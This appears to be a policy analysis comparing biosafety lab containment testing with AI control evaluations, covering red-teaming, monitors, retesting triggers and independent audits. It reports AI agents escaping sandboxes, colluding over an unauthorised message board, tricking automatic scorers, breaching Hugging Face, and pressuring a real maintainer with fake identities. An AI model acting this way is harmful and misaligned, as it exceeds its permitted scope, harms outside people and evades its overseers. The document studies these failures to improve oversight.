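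Even that test might not have been enough, because the agents combined several unknown flaws. A second barrier would have given them more to defeat, but they might have gotten through it too.

Some evidence suggests that a red team could have found the original vulnerability. When OpenAI used its models to review the same product after the incident, they found further vulnerabilities. The same review before the evaluation might have found some of them. However, after the incident OpenAI knew which product to examine and that it could be breached. A red team without that knowledge might have spent its time elsewhere.

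The red team would also have had to match the scale of the real search. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant these agents to work alone. A containment claim about one agent in one sandbox would therefore have described the wrong hazard, and a one-agent red team would have been much weaker than the group.

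OpenAI also had warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and found some cases of forbidden internet access. According to Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity caused the internal service to fail. The security team blocked one route and rebuilt the service, but the people leading the response did not know how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI resumed the evaluations. By 8 July the agents were online again, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July.

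Staff saw several signs that containment was failing but did not recognise what they meant. A control evaluation could have exposed this weakness if it had included the real on-call staff and recorded whether they stopped the run. So could a drill like the annual incident-response exercises in registered laboratories. A test of the sandbox alone would not have exposed it. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

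Better monitoring might have helped too. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning text, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Hindsight may have improved this estimate, because during the investigation OpenAI made its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, which they did not do with the alert in June.

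### Internet access given on purpose

AISI intentionally gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's limits, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

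Neither a laboratory-style check nor a red-team exercise, in its usual form, would have caught the problem. The check would have confirmed that the internet connection was open, as the design specified. The red team would have tried to escape the sandbox, which separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but the agents had no need to escape and none of them tried.

The fault was in the requirements. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it acknowledges that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. In laboratory terms, the setup passed verification but needed a new validation.

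Broader versions of both tests might have caught more. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the task within the rules. Someone checking that each task was solvable as written could have found the mistake. Fixing it would have removed one cause of the behaviour, but some agents went beyond their task even when they had the instructions they needed.

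In a control evaluation, the red team might have proposed the safety property "the agent never deceives a real person online", and AISI would have had no technical safeguard to enforce it. This is a good argument for a wider adversarial review, but someone would still have had to think of the property, and AISI writes that it did not anticipate agents using the connection to target real people.

A small, closely supervised propensity test might have revealed the behaviour even if no one had predicted it. Nine of the ten affected runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5. If each run with that model had independently carried the same 21% risk, 13 trial runs would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one such action. But the runs were not fully independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained activity, and later agents found and used accounts and other material it had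 left behind. A reliable trial would therefore probably have needed more than 13 runs.

Anthropic's later experiments support the idea of a trial. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident at Irregular, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing to in about 30%. But Anthropic designed this test after the incident. Its earlier pre-release tests had never combined mixed signals about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

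### Searching for gaps without scheming

All three organisations attributed their agents' behaviour to pursuing the assigned task. OpenAI described its models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the exercises, and AISI concluded that its agents were trying to solve the challenge they had been set. The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents found that they most often joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Greenblatt reports that these agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

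Hard or impossible tasks made the search more intense. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

An agent can therefore search hard for a gap in its containment without scheming. It may only need a goal, an obstacle and enough time. This partly answers the objection that control evaluations are too pessimistic, since most models are not hostile. Even a developer that fully trusts its model's aims has reason to test whether the sandbox would withstand a determined search.

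The distinction matters more when choosing safeguards. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 transcripts with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. OpenAI found that running its models with the instructions and software setup used in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. These measures are easy to apply and useful for an agent that is too eager to finish its task but, like the written rules in Siren, they would count for little in a control evaluation.

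The evidence about the models' motives is inconclusive, and Anthropic changed its own view of it. In July it considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that their behaviour was reckless. Mythos 5 continued its attack even after researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic accepted that it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs based on what they wrote.

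These incidents also cannot show how common scheming is. OpenAI's agents overloaded an internal service, and AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems. A scheming model would try to avoid such attention, so its attempts would be less likely to be discovered.

### Anthropic's rules for its testing partners

On 31 August, Anthropic published practices that it asks all organisations to follow when they test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. It acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its own escape testing had not covered some evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

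The new rules combine a laboratory-style check with an adversarial test. By default, partners must run cybersecurity evaluations in a sandbox with no internet access, and they must verify the configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model being tested look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. A person must supervise closely, and the model must stop and report if it escapes.

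The two tests are complementary because the configuration check can find an open connection quickly, while the escape test may find a flaw missing from the checklist. The check also makes the escape test safer. Unlike the oil mist in a filter test, the model is itself the hazard, so Anthropic wants partners to run the escape test without internet access and, ideally, inside a second sandbox.

Other rules address the causes of the summer's incidents more directly. Partners must confirm that each task is solvable and state which targets and actions are allowed. They should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves a connection open, the statement about access becomes false and a model may reason from it, whereas the instruction still applies.

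Partners must also monitor each run live and end it if the model exceeds its permitted scope, which has to be given to the monitor in advance. When Anthropic tested monitors that review transcripts afterwards, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that its environment was simulated. The company's new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

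The rules allow exceptions for tests that need the internet, as AISI's did. In those cases, Anthropic and the evaluator work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope. Anthropic and AISI would therefore have had to discuss the risk that AISI had not revisited.

The escape test is less reliable because the model may hold back. Anthropic recommends testing at length because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs, but it sets no minimum number of attempts. A partner could follow the rules by having one agent probe one sandbox, a much weaker search than the one OpenAI's 1,200 agents carried out.

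## How long a test result stays valid and who vouches for it

Anthropic asks its testing partners to check a sandbox before every cybersecurity evaluation, while a BSL-3 laboratory can rely for years on the fan-failure test it passed before it opened. The difference makes sense because buildings change more slowly than AI systems in most respects. The trustworthiness of a result also depends on the people who report it, and in both fields they often work for the organisation being tested.

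### When a laboratory has to test again

The Federal Select Agent Program requires new airflow failure tests after a major change to the ventilation or a major problem with it. BSL-4 labs must also repeat the tests every 365 days.

| | BSL-3 | BSL-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fans | Replacement | Replacement or repair |
| Duct valves and dampers | Replacement | Replacement, repair or modification |
| Controls | New or repaired wiring; new programming | New, repaired or modified control system; new programming |
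| Structure | Changes to the rooms | Changes to the containment areas; any event that compromises the barrier |
| Equipment on the ducts | Adding or removing a cabinet or fume hood | Adding or removing a cabinet or decontamination system |
| Problems | Frequent failures; faulty interlocks, alarms or connected cabinets; air seen flowing the wrong way | Recurring failures; faulty interlocks, alarms or connected cabinets |

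At BSL-3, the annual checks partly make up for the lack of a fixed interval. Staff confirm that air flows inwards on an ordinary day, test the alarms and service the exhaust fan motors, but they do not have to test whether a spare fan would take over. Suppose a spare fan has a 2% chance each year of developing a fault that shows only when someone tries to start it. If staff test it annually and repair any fault, it will be out of order about 1% of the time. If nobody tries it for ten years, the chance that it fails when needed rises to about 18%. Routine maintenance might reveal the fault sooner.

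Certification for safety cabinets has a firmer expiry date. A technician must recertify each cabinet by the date on its last certificate. According to the program's training slides, a laboratory may miss that date only if nobody uses the cabinet for work with listed pathogens until it is recertified, and the cabinet should carry a sign forbidding such work.

A list of triggers can work for a building because relatively few parts affect the airflow, engineers understand how each one does so, and most changes are recorded in work orders. Earlier tests also don't change how the air behaves in later ones. The BSL-4 list omits a change of pathogen, presumably because the fans move air the same way whatever virus is in it.

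The list of changes that require a new test does not help when nobody notices the change. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) describes a power failure at a new CDC building in Atlanta that housed a BSL-4 laboratory. Investigators found that construction workers on a neighbouring site had earlier cut a buried grounding cable, compromising the building's electrical system. No pathogen escaped. CDC could not have ordered a new test in response to the damage, because it did not know about it. Retesting at fixed intervals offers some protection against such events, provided the test uses the damaged part.

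### What makes an AI result out of date

The result of a control evaluation applies to one model with a particular set of tools, permissions and safeguards. A new tool may give the agent another way out, and a new monitor may miss attacks that the old one caught. Replacing the model changes the hazard. Zero Energy, the UK institute's simulated network, withstood GPT-5.6 Sol but not the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

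METR's reviews of Anthropic show how quickly a result can become outdated. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview. Changes to the wording of a risk report can also affect whether a review still holds. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, identified by date, and promised an updated review if later changes materially affected its opinion.

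A developer can argue that a new model is similar enough to an old one for the old test result to still apply. Anthropic did this in 2025, when it extended a report on Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.1. METR agreed, partly on the basis of confidential information about how the models differed. A laboratory makes a similar judgement when it decides that a repair is too minor to require a new airflow test. Engineers can measure whether a repaired fan moves the same amount of air, but there is no comparable measurement to show that two models are equally good at escaping.

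A result can also go out of date even when the system has not changed. Balesni and colleagues point out that researchers may discover flaws in the safeguards, new attacks may appear, and the model may learn about its safeguards during use. Among other precautions, they suggest keeping details of the safeguards secret and preventing copies of the model from sharing what they learn. Secrecy may keep a result valid for longer, but it makes the result harder for outsiders to check.

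METR (2026) reported in March that the exercise in which its researcher played a model inside Anthropic had found several new vulnerabilities, and that Anthropic had since patched some of them. Each patch should improve the monitoring, but a catch rate measured before the patch applies only to the old system.

Evaluators cannot pool attempts made before and after a change that might matter. If 300 escape attempts fail, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% per attempt. Another 300 failures would halve the bound if the system had stayed the same, but if someone made such a change to a safeguard in between, only the second 300 count. A company that makes such changes after every 50 attempts can never get the bound below about 6%, however many attempts it makes in total.

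OpenAI reached a similar conclusion after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) states that it is "not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once". An invariant is a property that must always hold, such as "no sandbox can reach the internet". OpenAI explains that its systems change rapidly and that staff can open a gap by mistake or by changing something that seems unrelated to security.

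Several seemingly unrelated changes can also combine to create a gap. If engineers make five changes a day for two weeks, the 70 changes form 2,415 pairs. A list of triggers that covers each change separately will miss a fault that only appears when two changes combine. OpenAI therefore recommends that organisations continuously use AI red teams to try to break their most important invariants. In August it was still developing its own tools for this and had begun with assessments by its existing security teams.

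### Reopening a safety case

Balesni and colleagues give an example safety case that covers one year of deployment. They assume that the agent's abilities will not increase significantly and that the safeguards will remain effective. BSL-4 airflow tests are also yearly, but the red team can reopen the safety case before the year ends. The judge may then pause or restrict the agent immediately or wait for new evaluations.

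This puts a lot of pressure on the judge. Before release, a decision against the company delays a product, but afterwards it may interrupt the work of thousands of customers. The company could reduce the pressure by deciding in advance which events require a new test. The list below is illustrative and isn't taken from any company's or regulator's policy.

| Event | Closest laboratory trigger | What to repeat |
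|---|---|---|
| A new model, or further training of the current one | None | The whole control evaluation, with a red team able to match the model |
| A new tool, permission or connection | A new cabinet on the exhaust ducts | The configuration check, then attacks that use the addition |
| A change to the sandbox | A structural change or a new damper | The configuration check and the escape attempts |
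| A change to the monitor or its alarm setting | New control programming | The measurements of attacks caught and false alarms |
| More copies of the agent, or a way for them to communicate | None | Attacks by a group of agents |
| A leak about the safeguards, or a newly published attack | None | Attacks by a red team with that knowledge |
| A missed alarm, or a real one that staff dismissed | A faulty alarm | A drill that runs from the alarm to the shutdown |
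| An unexplained crossing of the boundary | Air seen flowing the wrong way | Everything, with the agent out of use until it passes |
| 30 days since the last test | 365 days at BSL-4 | The configuration check and a fresh set of attacks |

Repeating the whole evaluation after every small change would be impractical, so most events require only part of it. The attacks may be affordable. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs against Zero Energy had a median cost of $168 each, and 300 attempts a week at that price would cost about $2.6 million a year. Finding enough people to judge the attacks and review the alarms could be harder.

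The company could find most of these events in its own records. But it may never hear about a leak, and small changes that each look unimportant can interact, so the 30-day test is also needed. As with cabinets, a sensible default would be to keep the agent out of use whenever a test is overdue.

### Who tests a laboratory

The technician who certifies a cabinet signs for the result and reports each test's acceptance criteria and data, so another technician can repeat the tests and compare results. Airflow tests offer less of this assurance. The Federal Select Agent Program's BSL-3 slides do not require an independent tester, so an institution could use its own engineer. Federal inspectors are independent, but much of their checklist covers whether the institution ran its own tests.

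An independent tester also needs a standard to test against. In 2009 GAO recommended that the government develop national standards for designing, building, commissioning and operating high-containment laboratories. In 2013 it found there were still none. The investigation at CDC showed why this mattered. Officials said the usual procedures under local building codes did not require anyone to monitor the grounding of the new building.

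GAO's 2013 recommendation on standards only asked the White House science office to examine the need for them. GAO closed the recommendation after the office reported in May 2013 that a working group was doing so, and its current status of "Closed – Implemented" does not mean the problem has been solved. CIDRAP's *GAO report reiterates biolab oversight gaps* reports that officials at the science office opposed a single oversight body because it could be too broad and cumbersome.

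The federal verification policies have since filled part of the gap, but they apply only to institutions with listed pathogens and cover testing, not design or construction. The US biosafety manual is still advisory. The closing of the recommendation is therefore not evidence that binding national standards exist.

### Who tests an AI developer

METR has no legal right to enter a developer's offices, so it depends on invitations and their terms. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. Anthropic shared an unredacted copy of its report and responded to a checklist of assumptions. METR wanted to compare those responses with interviews of employees who had not seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's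 estimates of the computing power behind the models. A nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic read METR's review before publication, but Anthropic made no changes to it.

The review found a mistake. Anthropic had first indicated that its training put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning text. Such pressure can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of that text. When METR asked for details, Anthropic found on checking again that the pressure might not have been negligible, and it revised parts of its report.

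This shows that questions from outside reviewers can catch an honest error, but it doesn't show that they would catch a deliberate one. When METR announced the review, it acknowledged that its practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game them. A control evaluation treats the model as an adversary, but METR had to assume that the developer was acting in good faith.

METR obtained better terms in early 2026, when it assessed the internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies had no right to approve the public report. METR assessed each company as a whole rather than a particular model, and tentatively planned another round for late 2026. A regular schedule keeps a review from expiring with the next release, but the findings still describe the models and safeguards of a particular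 month.

METR also wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Companies could redact or anonymise their non-public information, and until they approved its use they could leave without public notice. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company withdrew in addition to the four that took part. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stood by its conclusions but said that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected the process.

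The investigation of the Hugging Face incident had tighter limits. Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, and two METR staff members spent six days at OpenAI, which had planned for two days. They agreed to answer seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. Their remit did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach or OpenAI's planned repairs. Their report is therefore good evidence about the agents' behaviour, but not about the containment that OpenAI has built since.

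The investigators could not query the main model or look directly at data in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI selected about 285 transcripts for their first two visits and gave them a much fuller set on the third. To check how complete that set was, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is a useful check on evidence supplied by the organisation under investigation, but OpenAI had also supplied the messages.

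The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that it lied to them but could not rule it out. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators worried that developers might stop inviting outsiders if the experience went badly, and they said this affected some drafting and redaction decisions but not their conclusions.

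### The Illinois audit

From 2028, Illinois will require independent audits of large AI developers under a law the governor signed on 6 July 2026, the first US state law to do so (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The computing threshold does not measure ability, so a more efficient model could be more capable and still fall below it. The laws in California and New York require developers to describe their use of third parties but do not require an audit, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

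The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* addresses several weaknesses in METR's arrangements. It requires an annual audit, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays, but the fee cannot depend on the findings. Auditors must get all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents, although the developer can restrict note-taking or require them to work on its premises. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. A developer that fails to have the audit done can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation.

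However, the audit tests whether a developer complies with the law, not whether a sandbox would contain a model. The law requires each developer to write and follow a safety framework, and the auditor reports whether it has substantially done so. This is closer to a federal inspector's checklist than to a fan-failure test. The auditor does not have to attack any system, but could determine whether the developer ran the tests it promised.

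The law also lets the developer decide what triggers an update or a new test. The framework must explain how the company revisits and updates it, "including any criteria that trigger updates", and the company must review it at least once a year. A developer could list events that require a new containment test, but the auditor can check whether it followed such a list only if the framework includes one. In biosafety, by contrast, the Federal Select Agent Program supplies the examples of major changes and problems, and institutions cannot remove any of them.

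It is also unclear who will do the audits. The law requires demonstrated competence, including experience of working with technical experts in AI safety. An opinion column in The Korea Times (2026) points out that this is almost the whole qualification standard, and that there is no licence, registry or professional board. Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards, but the law specifies no technical tests, so two auditors could examine the same safeguards with different methods and both sign a favourable report. A biosafety cabinet technician, by contrast, can look up what to measure and which results are acceptable in NSF/ANSI 49.
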